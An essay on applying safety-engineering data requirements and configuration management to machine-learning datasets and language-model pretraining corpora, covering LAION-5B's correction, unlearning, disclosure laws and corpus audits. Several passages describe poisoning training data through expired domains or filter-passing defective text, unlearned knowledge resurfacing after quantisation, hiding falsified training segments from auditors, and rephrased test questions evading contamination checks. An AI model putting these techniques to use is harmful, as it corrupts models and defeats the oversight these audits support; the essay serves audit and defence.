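BSI, the British national standards body, published a longer example, Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Hawkins, who also worked on AMLAS, uses the same four data properties to apply it to a traffic sign detector. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign.

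One requirement is that the images represent each viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The first three have four levels each and the others have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 combinations to cover. Even if every image showed a different combination, more than 22,000 combinations would have no image. Some, perhaps including strong glare in thick fog, are not viable, but the dataset is probably still far from complete.

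Hawkins reports a shortfall in a single feature, heavy rain. His remedy is to add synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy.

Two other requirements show how much depends on the wording:

- *All signs in the images must be ones found on UK roads.* The pictures come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that the UK does not use. The remaining images are relevant, but this does not supply any British signs that are missing from German roads.
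- *There must be equal numbers of each sign.* Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the developers combine them into one class. This improves the balance by changing what counts as a class, which is fine if the car should react to all of these warnings in the same way.

The example is an illustration, not a real car's safety case. It is still useful because it records the discrepancies and the reasons for accepting them, so a reader can disagree with those reasons.

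### What other documents require of data

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like a component that can fail. According to Hawkins, developers must define a lifecycle for the dataset, analyse how and why it could be insufficient, and determine whether an insufficiency could violate a safety requirement. They must then set dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate these insufficiencies and can be traced to the safety requirements.

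IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC PAS 63621, 2026) comes closer to the style of IEC 61508. Manufacturers derive data requirements from the device's intended use and give reasons for the characteristics and acceptance criteria they choose. They must then verify the datasets against these criteria and document any differences. If a dataset fails, they must determine whether the fault lay in the data, the process that produced it or a missing requirement. They must also document how the data covers the intended patients and operating environment.

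The specification uses the term "data of unknown provenance" for data that lacks adequate records of how it was collected. BSI notes that the specification's six stages, from data requirements to decommissioning, closely follow the framework in ISO/IEC 5259-1. The specification is a provisional type of document, which IEC withdraws automatically after four years.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), the general report on AI in safety functions, gives information rather than requirements. Its introduction warns that a model is incorrect if its training data does not cover important cases, and that training on ever more examples of common cases can steer a model away from rare but equally real ones. In the contents list of ISO/IEC's 2023 draft, an annex on verification has headings on the coverage and diversity of data for identified risks.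 Another annex maps ISO/IEC 5338 onto IEC 61508, so the drafters had already looked for counterparts between the two standards.

Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, goes further because Part 1 is intended to set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The series was still in development in 2026, and comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which covers examples of application, closed on 11 April that year.

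The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "learning assurance" to mean showing that developers have found and corrected errors in a learning process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, with data management and training in the middle. EASA (2024) reported on a project to find methods for assessing whether data is representative and whether a model will generalise beyond it.

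The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is late. In August 2025, its developers, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page now lists 31 December 2026 for the draft.

### Conditions that nobody listed

All these checks for completeness measure the data against conditions that somebody thought of, so they cannot reveal a condition that everyone missed. The forklift engineers could fill all 8,748 cells in their table and still have no picture of a worker carrying a large sheet of cardboard that hides everything but his feet and hands. Paterson and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how to show that an operating domain is complete.

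Developers can partly address this by adding to the list. If the network makes more mistakes in bright sunlight during internal tests, they add sunlight as a condition and collect more images. People who look for failures when they collect verification data will find some conditions that the original list missed.

Engineers can also monitor the system during use. SMIRK has a second network that compresses each camera image and then tries to reconstruct it. This network was trained on the same kind of images as the pedestrian detector, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. The system then rejects the object and does not brake for it. This helps prevent false alarms, but a pedestrian who looks unusual could be rejected too, and SMIRK continues to ignore any object it has rejected. The monitor works only for objects at least 10 metres away, because its results at close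 range are highly unreliable.

People monitoring a system can find problems that no detector was designed to catch. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. During its deployment, staff discovered that the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, and the team then went back to the hazard analysis.

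These are good reasons to keep a list of conditions and revise it. The list may still be incomplete when the system enters service, so other safeguards, such as an attentive driver or a low speed limit, remain important.

### Good data does not guarantee a good model

Another objection is that a model can learn the wrong thing from excellent data. AMLAS acknowledges this and lets developers claim only that their data is sufficient to make a safe model possible, not that data alone guarantees that the model will meet the safety requirements.

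In Hawkins's example, the dataset does not by itself determine which model goes into the car. The developers train many candidate models on the same data, and each turns out differently. They discard those that fail the internal tests and choose from the rest by how well each balances missed signs against false alarms.

The later stages of AMLAS require separate evidence about the model. In the same example, the model has to reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines how reliably it finds, classifies and locates signs. The developers add more and more artificial haze to the test images, and the chosen model meets the target up to a haze level of 0.5. If thicker haze is likely on the road, they have to improve the model or restrict where the car can drive.

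For some small networks, engineers can prove that slight changes to an image will not change the answer. Paterson and colleagues say that these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks that industry uses. They also say that how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective is still an open question. Better coverage plausibly leads to fewer accidents, but nobody can yet calculate how many fewer to expect from filling a particular cell.

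### The operating domain

Data requirements of this kind are possible only if someone can describe where the system will operate and for what purpose. SMIRK's description is very narrow. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a full safety case.

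The description supplies the rows and columns of the coverage table. Developers also use it to decide what to leave out, such as images of heavy snow. In ISO/PAS 8800, a definition of the input space serves this purpose, and in IEC PAS 63621, the intended use of the device and its patients do. The task must also have answers that people can check, such as whether there is a pedestrian in the picture.

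Even for a bounded task, the data requirements may not cover everything the model has learned from. Borg and colleagues trained their pedestrian detector from scratch, but Hawkins's developers save time by starting with a network from an autonomous truck and training it further on traffic signs. Their data requirements apply to the sign images but not to the data used to train the original network. The developers argue that driving scenes are similar enough for both vehicles. This is reasonable, but much less specific than a count of images in heavy rain.

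Language models make this gap much wider. Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as image classifiers, not for large language models. Part of the method would still work if the factory adapted a language model to sort maintenance reports into twelve types of fault. The engineers could list the machines, the faults and the languages the staff write in, then check that the examples for adapting and testing the model cover them. They could not derive requirements for the pretraining corpus in the same way, because the model's developers assembled it before anyone had thought of this task.

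## Putting a web-scale corpus under configuration management

Developers of a frontier model cannot write data requirements for every future use of its pretraining corpus, but they can know exactly which text the model learned from and allow no unrecorded changes to that text. This is configuration management, and ISO/IEC 5338 includes a process for it in clause 6.3.5.

The process has four tasks, which *Description of Configuration Management Process* defines in a line each. For the pressure shutdown, they would look like this:

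- *Identification* means defining the product and its documents, as the list of versions in release 1.0 does.
- *Change control* means that nobody lowers the limit to 7.5 bar without an approved request.
- *Status accounting* means keeping information about the state of the product available. A maintenance manager can look up which plants still run release 1.0.
- *Audit* means checking that the product and its documents agree. An auditor compares the code in the controller with the code in the archive.

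### Fingerprinting 15 trillion tokens

Suppose a corpus has 15 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents. A token of English text is about four characters long, so at 4 bytes per token the corpus takes up

15 × 10¹² × 4 bytes = 60 × 10¹² bytes = 60 terabytes

This fits on three large hard drives. To identify the documents, the developers can compute a cryptographic hash of each one, a 32-byte number that works like a fingerprint. If someone changes a single comma, the hash is completely different. A list of all the hashes, called a manifest, takes up

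10 × 10⁹ × 32 bytes = 320 gigabytes

or about half a percent of the size of the text. A single processor core that hashes 500 megabytes a second would need about 33 hours for the whole corpus.

Training costs far more than storing the corpus. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴. If a graphics processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training costs about $9 million. Storing 60 terabytes at $20 per terabyte per month would cost $144,000 over ten years, less than 2% of that, and the percentage is even lower for larger models. Cost is therefore a poor reason for not keeping the text that went into the model, although the raw crawl takes much more space because it includes menus, page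 code and everything the filters discard.

The developers can also reduce the manifest to a single 32-byte value by hashing the fingerprints in pairs, then repeating this with the results until one hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, which has 34 levels for 10 billion documents. If anyone alters a document, the final hash changes. The developers can prove that a page belongs to the corpus by producing the page and 34 other hashes, which total about a kilobyte, without showing any other page.

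Identification is therefore the easy part, but it establishes only which text is in the corpus, not whether that text is acceptable. It also matches only exact copies. If a website reprints a forum thread under a different heading, the reprint has a different hash.

### When the corpus is a list of addresses

Some developers have released lists of web addresses instead of the content. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION released for training image models. It has about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to a picture on the public web. The dataset contains no images, so users have to download them separately (LAION, 2023).

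Two teams that download the same dataset of image links a year apart get different images, because some links no longer work and others lead to something new. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit this by buying expired domain names that appear in such datasets and putting their own images at the old addresses.

LAION responded by computing hashes of the original images, so that users could reject any download that did not match. This protects against substitution but also rejects harmless changes, such as heavier compression by the image's owner. A hash also cannot restore an image that has disappeared from the web, so a team that wants a real baseline has to keep the content as well.

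### What to record besides the documents

A manifest of the finished corpus does not explain how the developers produced it or how they used it in training. Take the forum thread about cleaning a carburettor. To reconstruct what it contributed to a training run, the developers would need to record:

- *The crawl date.* The thread may have had 12 replies in March and 30 in June, so its address alone does not identify the text.
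- *The extraction code.* One version of the software may keep users' signatures under each post, and the next may remove them.
- *The filters, their versions and their thresholds.* Small settings can have large effects. Lowering FineWeb-Edu's minimum score for educational value from 3 to 2 increases the corpus from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion.
- *The mixture weights.* If a source has n tokens and supplies a share w of a training run of T tokens, the model sees each of its documents wT/n times on average. With 0.75 trillion tokens of computer code and a weight of 10% in a run of 15 trillion, that is twice.
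- *The order.* The effect of a document depends on what the model has already learned. Writing out the order of 10 billion documents at 8 bytes each takes only 80 gigabytes.
- *The synthetic data.* If a model rewrote the thread as a list of questions and answers, the record should include the name and version of that model, its instructions and the original thread.

Software companies already use a bill of materials, a list of a product's components, to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects their products. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats, now also have fields for datasets and models. A *data bill of materials* for a language model might have one line for each source, giving its supplier, licence, crawl date, filter version and the hash of a manifest that identifies the individual documents. The format does not guarantee that the entries are correct or complete, so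 someone still has to check them.

### Open corpora

Several projects have shown that this degree of control is possible. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same corpus, the Pile, in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, or saved versions, of each model, along with software to reconstruct which tokens the model had seen by each checkpoint. The researchers also used these records to measure how a change in the training data affected gender bias. They returned to a late checkpoint of several models, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training.

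Later projects have worked on a larger scale:

- Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code and checkpoints. The pretraining mixture, from a corpus called Dolma 3, has about 6 trillion tokens.
- The Common Pile, from 2025, contains 8 terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain.
- The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, the same number as in the calculation above, using only openly available data. It also applied website owners' later objections to older crawls. If a site blocked AI crawlers in 2025, the team removed the pages that earlier crawls had collected from it.
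- Marin, a project that began at Stanford, comes closest to change control in the engineering sense. Its researchers propose each experiment in a public forum, submit the code for review and leave the results online, including those of failed runs.

These models are less capable than the best closed ones, but recording hashes and filter versions doesn't get harder as models improve. Frontier developers do have more sources, more synthetic data and more people making changes at once, so they need better tools and more discipline.

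An open corpus can also lose data to legal complaints. The Pile included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, which its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from rights holders. The records for Pythia are still excellent, but nobody can obtain the complete corpus from its original source. Configuration management requires developers to keep old baselines, but the law may require them to delete part of one. They can keep the hash of a deleted document and the reason for deleting it, which at least preserves the history.

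### One correction to LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the best-documented case of correcting a web-scale dataset. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the dataset the same day and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it.

The correction took eight months. LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes of known illegal images and links from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and more from Thiel. It compared them with its own hashes, which it had computed earlier to guard against substituted images. The comparison identified 2,236 links for removal, including Thiel's 1,008, without anyone having to open them. Many of these links were probably dead by then. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal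 private information about children.

LAION had recorded the earlier hashes to guard against a different threat. Without them, it would have had to download billions of pictures again, including some that were illegal to possess, and many would have disappeared or changed by then.

The corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. Besides removing the known links, LAION filtered entries using an automatic score for how likely a picture is to be unsuitable. One version leaves out 65 million entries that had both a high score and suspicious words in the text, and a stricter version leaves out 176 million. The stricter version should therefore contain about 5.62 billion of the original 5.8 billion entries, but LAION gives the total as 5.53 billion. An auditor would ask LAION to explain the difference of nearly 100 million, which may simply be due to rounding or another cleaning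 step.

LAION also had to get other people's copies corrected. Users can compare an old copy with the new list and delete every link that isn't on the list. A change record should normally show exactly what changed and why, but this one would have been a directory of illegal material, so LAION hid the dangerous links among several dozen million harmless ones. The exception is sensible, but the correction only works for users who know about it and act on it. Hugging Face has disabled at least one old copy on its platform, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, directs visitors to the new version.

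Hugging Face's pages also show that a record can become wrong without anyone editing it. The old address of the dataset's English part now leads to the corrected version. LAION's page there lists Idefics among the models trained on that version, but Hugging Face released Idefics in August 2023, a year before the corrected dataset existed. The link between model and dataset evidently relied on the dataset's name. If it had included a version number or a hash, it would still point to the old baseline.

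### From the corpus to the models

Correcting LAION-5B did not change models already trained on it. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the corrected dataset but called for developers to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery. One was an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company Runway removed it from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement and described the removal as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. Another Hugging Face account soon offered a copy.

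An engineer who changes a requirement for the pressure shutdown first works out what else the change affects. For an image model, this would mean finding out whether its developers used the pictures in question. Most of the illegal images scored above 0.95 on LAION's scale for unsuitable pictures, so a team that kept only pictures below 0.1 would probably have excluded nearly all of them, but it can work this out only if it recorded its threshold.

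The problem extends to derived models. People had adapted Stable Diffusion to particular styles and subjects, often combined several adapted versions, and published the results. Removing the original model from one website does not affect these derived models. They also inherited whatever the original had learned, even if their makers used only harmless pictures.

Synthetic text can also transfer what one language model has learned to another. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic training data. If OpenAI had to remove a document from GPT-5.4's corpus, it would also have to consider the synthetic text GPT-5.4 had generated for training later models. Searching that text for the document's original wording would miss any paraphrases.

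### Changing a trained model

The reliable way to remove a document's influence is to retrain the model without it. If the developers know where the document occurred in training and kept a checkpoint from just before, they can leave the document out and resume from that checkpoint instead of starting over. For a document at a random position, this repeats half the run on average.

The saving disappears quickly when there are more documents. If k documents lie at random positions, the first occurs on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, so the developers have to repeat

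k/(k + 1)

of the training. For nine documents, that is 90%. The carburettor thread alone could count as nine if other sites had copied it eight times. A developer that receives removal requests every week cannot answer each one like this, so it makes sense to collect them and apply them to the next model.

*Unlearning* is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text, without the cost of retraining. A simple method reverses the sign in the training step. Ordinary training on a document d subtracts η∇L_d(θ) from the parameters, and unlearning adds it:

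θ_new = θ + η ∇L_d(θ)

Taking a reversed training step on a document d makes its text less probable, but it does not restore the model that would have existed without d, because every later step started from parameters that d had already changed. Too many reversed steps also damage the model's other abilities. Newer methods therefore combine reversed steps with ordinary training on text the model should remember, or disrupt the model's internal processing of the unwanted subject.

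Experiments suggest that unlearning methods often hide knowledge without removing it. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and asked about the others. They chose the facts so that knowing one would not help in guessing another. The models still recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the parameters.

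Even routine compression can restore knowledge that a model had unlearned. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that models made to unlearn while preserving their general abilities retained about 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after their parameters were rounded to 4 bits each. A developer could therefore test the full model, conclude that the removal had worked, and release a compressed version that retained most of the unwanted knowledge.

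Results are better when developers act before or during training. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations filtered text related to biological threats out of a corpus and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times more than models treated after training. Another team trained a partly reset copy of a model on the outputs of the model's unlearned version. This was about as robust as retraining on filtered data, but still needed 60–80% of the computing power.

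Developers can also plan for data removal when they design a model. With FlexOlmo, a design that Ai2 published in 2025, the owners of different datasets train separate modules of one model, and users can switch off a module to exclude its data. This works well for a publisher that wants to withdraw a whole archive, but it does not help with one thread in the general web data, because the shared part of the model has learned from that data.

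The Swiss AI Initiative has chosen a more modest solution for Apertus. It publishes a file based on people's requests to delete their personal data and advises users to download it every six months and use it to filter the model's answers. The model stays the same, so the people who made the requests are not protected when someone runs it without the file. This is still honest change control if the records distinguish between the corrected corpus, the unchanged model and the filter.

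A complete record for the carburettor thread might show that the developers removed it from corpus baseline 8, that they trained the current model on baseline 7 and will train the next one on baseline 8, and that a filter has blocked the author's telephone number since 3 May. Engineers handle known faults in other products the same way when they cannot repair every unit immediately. How long the current model may stay in service depends on the harm it could do.

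### What the law requires developers to disclose

Status accounting lets a company look up which corpus a model was trained on and which corrections are outstanding, but outsiders rely on what the company discloses. The European Union and California recently introduced disclosure rules, largely to address copyright and privacy concerns.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is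 higher.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level" summary of their training datasets. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the law may also apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model, in which case it would cover some of the derived models that are hard to track.

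The following table compares these rules with OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026:

| Item | EU template | California AB 2013 | GPT-6 Astra summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Number of data points, as a range if preferred | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one | Sources or owners | Common Crawl, with no snapshot named; others by type |
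| Websites crawled | Top 10% of domains by amount of content | No list of sites | Types of site |
| Collection dates | First and last month of crawling | Period of collection | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Filtering | General description of measures against illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data | Kinds of filter that "may" be included |
| Synthetic data | Names of models on the market, description of others | Whether the developer used it | Three named models; internal and third-party models unnamed |
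| Mixture weights and order | Not required | Not required | Not given |

Neither law requires enough detail to identify a baseline. The top range in the EU template starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a corpus could double from 15 to 30 trillion without changing the entry. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had called for exact sizes and a precise composition. The Commission decided against requiring the exact mix, partly to protect trade secrets. It does require an update when further training adds enough new data to affect the summary, but no similar rule covers data that a provider removes.

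### What developers disclose in practice

Compliance in Europe started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five documents to assess in January 2026. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One of the five was an unlabelled Microsoft file that resembled the template. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

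The approach of enforcement led to more published summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office could impose fines. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries. Its page *GPAI Training Transparency* lists another 46 models that the lab believes need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and several Gemini models. The list is preliminary, and there may be summaries that nobody has found.

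The lab grades the summaries on transparency and usefulness. Apertus received an A and an A+, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. These grades measure how well a provider answered the questions in the template, not how well it controls its data. Bria AI, for example, did well partly because it uses only licensed images, and the template requires very little information about those.

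The gaps in the large providers' summaries are more informative than the grades. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers name Common Crawl but not the version, although Common Crawl labels each snapshot by date. This is like listing "steel" on a bill of materials without the type. No provider had named the websites it crawled. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes them by categories such as technical documentation and reference sites, and mentions endings such as .com and .org. The template calls for a list and suggests supplying it as a downloadable file, although providers could cite the phrase "summarised narrative form" in the Commission's notice in their defence.

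OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its crawled data for GPT-6 Astra, but the company was founded in December 2015, so somebody else must have collected the earliest pages. OpenAI also applies the information on types and quantities of data to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The record therefore covers versions that did not exist when OpenAI wrote it, whereas a configuration record normally describes one fixed version.

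The Californian disclosures are even more general. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published theirs by 1 January, according to a legal update on Mondaq. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the sources of its systems as a group and puts their size at trillions of tokens.

System cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, add little. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of the data for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as "a proprietary mix" of public web pages, third-party data, users' data and internally generated data. The companies' internal records are probably much better than their public summaries, though outsiders cannot tell how complete those records are. To repeat a successful run or investigate a failed one, a company needs to know which data went into it.

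Better lists of sources would still omit the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset, and *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure will not produce accountability while these remain hidden. A safety engineer would agree, because a change record includes the reason for the change. A record that a developer raised a filter's threshold from 2 to 3 is more useful if it also includes what the developer was trying to keep out.

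### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have four main reasons for not publishing more. The first is *trade secrets*, since a competitor could copy a good selection of sources and weights without paying for the experiments behind it. xAI sued California over AB 2013 shortly before the law took effect, partly on trade-secret grounds. AI CERTS's *California’s Data Transparency Law* reports that a federal judge refused to block enforcement.

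*Litigation* is probably just as important. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and a complete manifest would make it much easier for other rights holders to sue. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative asked California's legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Avoiding lawsuits is an understandable motive but a weak argument for secrecy, because secrecy withholds information from the people who may have a claim.

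Privacy is a stronger argument against publishing the corpus. It contains names, addresses and medical stories that people posted and may since have deleted, and publishing it would spread them further. Publishing only the hashes would protect privacy only partly, because anyone with a copy of a page can compute its hash and check whether the page is in the corpus.

The last reason is *security*. An attacker who knows which sites a developer crawls and how its filters work can plant text that will pass them. Carlini could easily find the expired domains because the lists of addresses were public. But Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was open, and nobody outside the companies can examine a closed corpus that way.

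All four reasons concern publication. None prevents a developer from keeping a full record or showing it to someone who has promised to keep it confidential.

### Confidential audits

Some confidential access already exists. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. The AI Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including where the data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how many data points there are. This documentation is closer to a configuration record than the public summary is.

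The AI Office has started to use its powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sought information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. However, when the AI Office checks the public summaries, it does not examine whether a provider used particular works. A configuration management auditor would have to check this, at least for a sample.

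Such an audit could begin on the day of release, when the developer gives the auditor the 32-byte root hash of its Merkle tree. The hash reveals nothing useful about the corpus, but it lets the auditor detect whether the developer has since replaced any documents. The auditor could later draw 1,000 entries from the manifest at random, request the documents, recompute their hashes, and run the recorded extraction code and filters on the raw pages to check whether they produce the same text.

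This would show that the records agree with the stored corpus, but not that the model learned from that corpus. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a way to check what the model was trained on. The developer gives the auditor the training data in the order it was used, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor picks a segment of the training at random, repeats it from the preceding checkpoint and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

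Suppose the run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified the records for 50 of them. If the auditor repeats 59 segments, the chance of picking at least one of the false ones is about

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

The check costs about 6% as much as the original training, or roughly $500,000 for the $9 million model. If the developer has falsified only one segment, the chance of detecting it falls to about 6%. Parallel computers also add numbers in different orders, so a repeated run may not match exactly even when the developer is honest. The auditor has to allow for small differences, and a developer might be able to hide a small manipulation among them.

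## Verifying a corpus too large to read

An auditor can confirm that a developer's manifest matches its stored corpus and still not know whether the corpus is acceptable. For that, somebody first has to state what the corpus must be like. Three kinds of data requirement are possible for a pretraining corpus:

- *Exclusion requirements* state what the corpus must not contain, such as child abuse material, questions from the tests that developers will use to evaluate the model, or detailed knowledge of how to make weapons.
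- *Process requirements* state how documents must enter the corpus. For example, every document must have a provenance record and must have passed version 4 of the quality filter.
- *Sufficiency requirements* state what the corpus must contain enough of for the model to behave safely.

### Which requirements a developer can write

Most of the data requirements for the forklift brake were sufficiency requirements, which its engineers derived from a list of conditions in the yard. A general-purpose language model has no such list, and nobody can derive a complete set of sufficiency requirements for it, because people will use it for tasks that its developer never considered. The developer could still require at least 1,000 documents on recognising a stroke in each language the model supports, and a program could count them, but nobody knows whether 1,000 are enough.

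Exclusion requirements are easier to write because they depend less on the task. Abuse material, for example, is unacceptable in any model's corpus. Some exclusions are much easier to define than others. A program can check whether a document contains any of 5,000 listed test questions word for word, but to apply "no detailed knowledge of biological weapons", somebody has to decide how detailed a virology textbook can be. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared several filters for the same hazardous subject. The strictest removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and the most lenient removed 0.94%. Without a more exact definition, a developer could use either filter and claim to have met the requirement.

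Process requirements are the easiest to check, because a program can check every record. Developers tend to describe their filtering in these terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. An auditor cannot learn from a list of steps how many unwanted documents got through. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

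Exclusion and sufficiency requirements can also conflict. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies of language models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on such text. A model may need examples of abuse to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies to tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, but not to scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a small part of the corpus.

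### Passing the filters

A document can meet every process requirement and still be wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studies tools that opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Three researchers examined 322 of its documents and found at least one defect, such as a false fact or broken logic, in 68% of them.

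The team then ran the tool's code through a reproduction of the filters for StarCoder2, a programming model. The filters accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of real source code from GitHub, although about two thirds of the code documents in the sample were defective. The filters worked as designed, since they check properties such as format and structure. In a related test on machine-generated web pages, a trivial formatting change raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

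Zhang and colleagues found that 564 distinct documents from three such sources were already in Common Crawl, and one page was in FineWeb. These are tiny numbers for archives of this size, and the StarCoder2 test showed only what would happen if someone uploaded the code to public repositories. Still, an auditor who checked only whether each document had passed the stated filters would have approved nearly all of the faulty code.

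### What corpus audits have found

Auditors can also start from the documents themselves. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4, a filtered web corpus of about 156 billion tokens that Google had built to train language models. They found that the largest single source was Google's patent site, which included patents machine-translated into English. They also found questions from several tests that researchers were using to evaluate models.

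The audit's most instructive finding was about deleted text. Google's researchers had removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. According to the audit, this removed about 42% of documents in African American English but only about 6% of those in White American English. Less than a third of the deleted documents that the auditors examined were mainly sexual. The corpus met the requirement that it contain no listed words, and an auditor who looked only at the remaining text would have missed these losses.

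In 2023, Yanai Elazar and colleagues published *What's In My Big Data?*, a set of tools for searching and counting text, and applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. About half of the documents in two of them, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. The team also looked for personal data, toxic language and test questions.

These audits show that useful checks are possible even on a corpus too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. A program can count every duplicate, for example, but it can find only what someone thought to look for.

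### Test questions in the corpus

Test questions should be the easiest content to exclude from a training corpus, because developers have the exact wording. If the answers were in a model's training data, a high score is poor evidence of its ability. This problem, known as contamination, affects safety tests as well as tests of mathematics or programming.

The usual check looks for long word sequences that a document shares with a test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, using 13-word sequences for most tests, but a bug made the filter miss some overlaps. The company discovered this after training, when starting again would have cost too much, so it compared the model's scores on clean and possibly contaminated questions and reported the problem. A safety engineer would call this a documented nonconformity and ask who had the authority to accept it.

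Checks that match words miss rephrased test questions. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions. The usual overlap check did not detect them, and the model scored about as well as GPT-4, a far more capable model. Developers now add a lot of synthetic text to their corpora, including paraphrases, so this gap probably matters more than it did in 2023.

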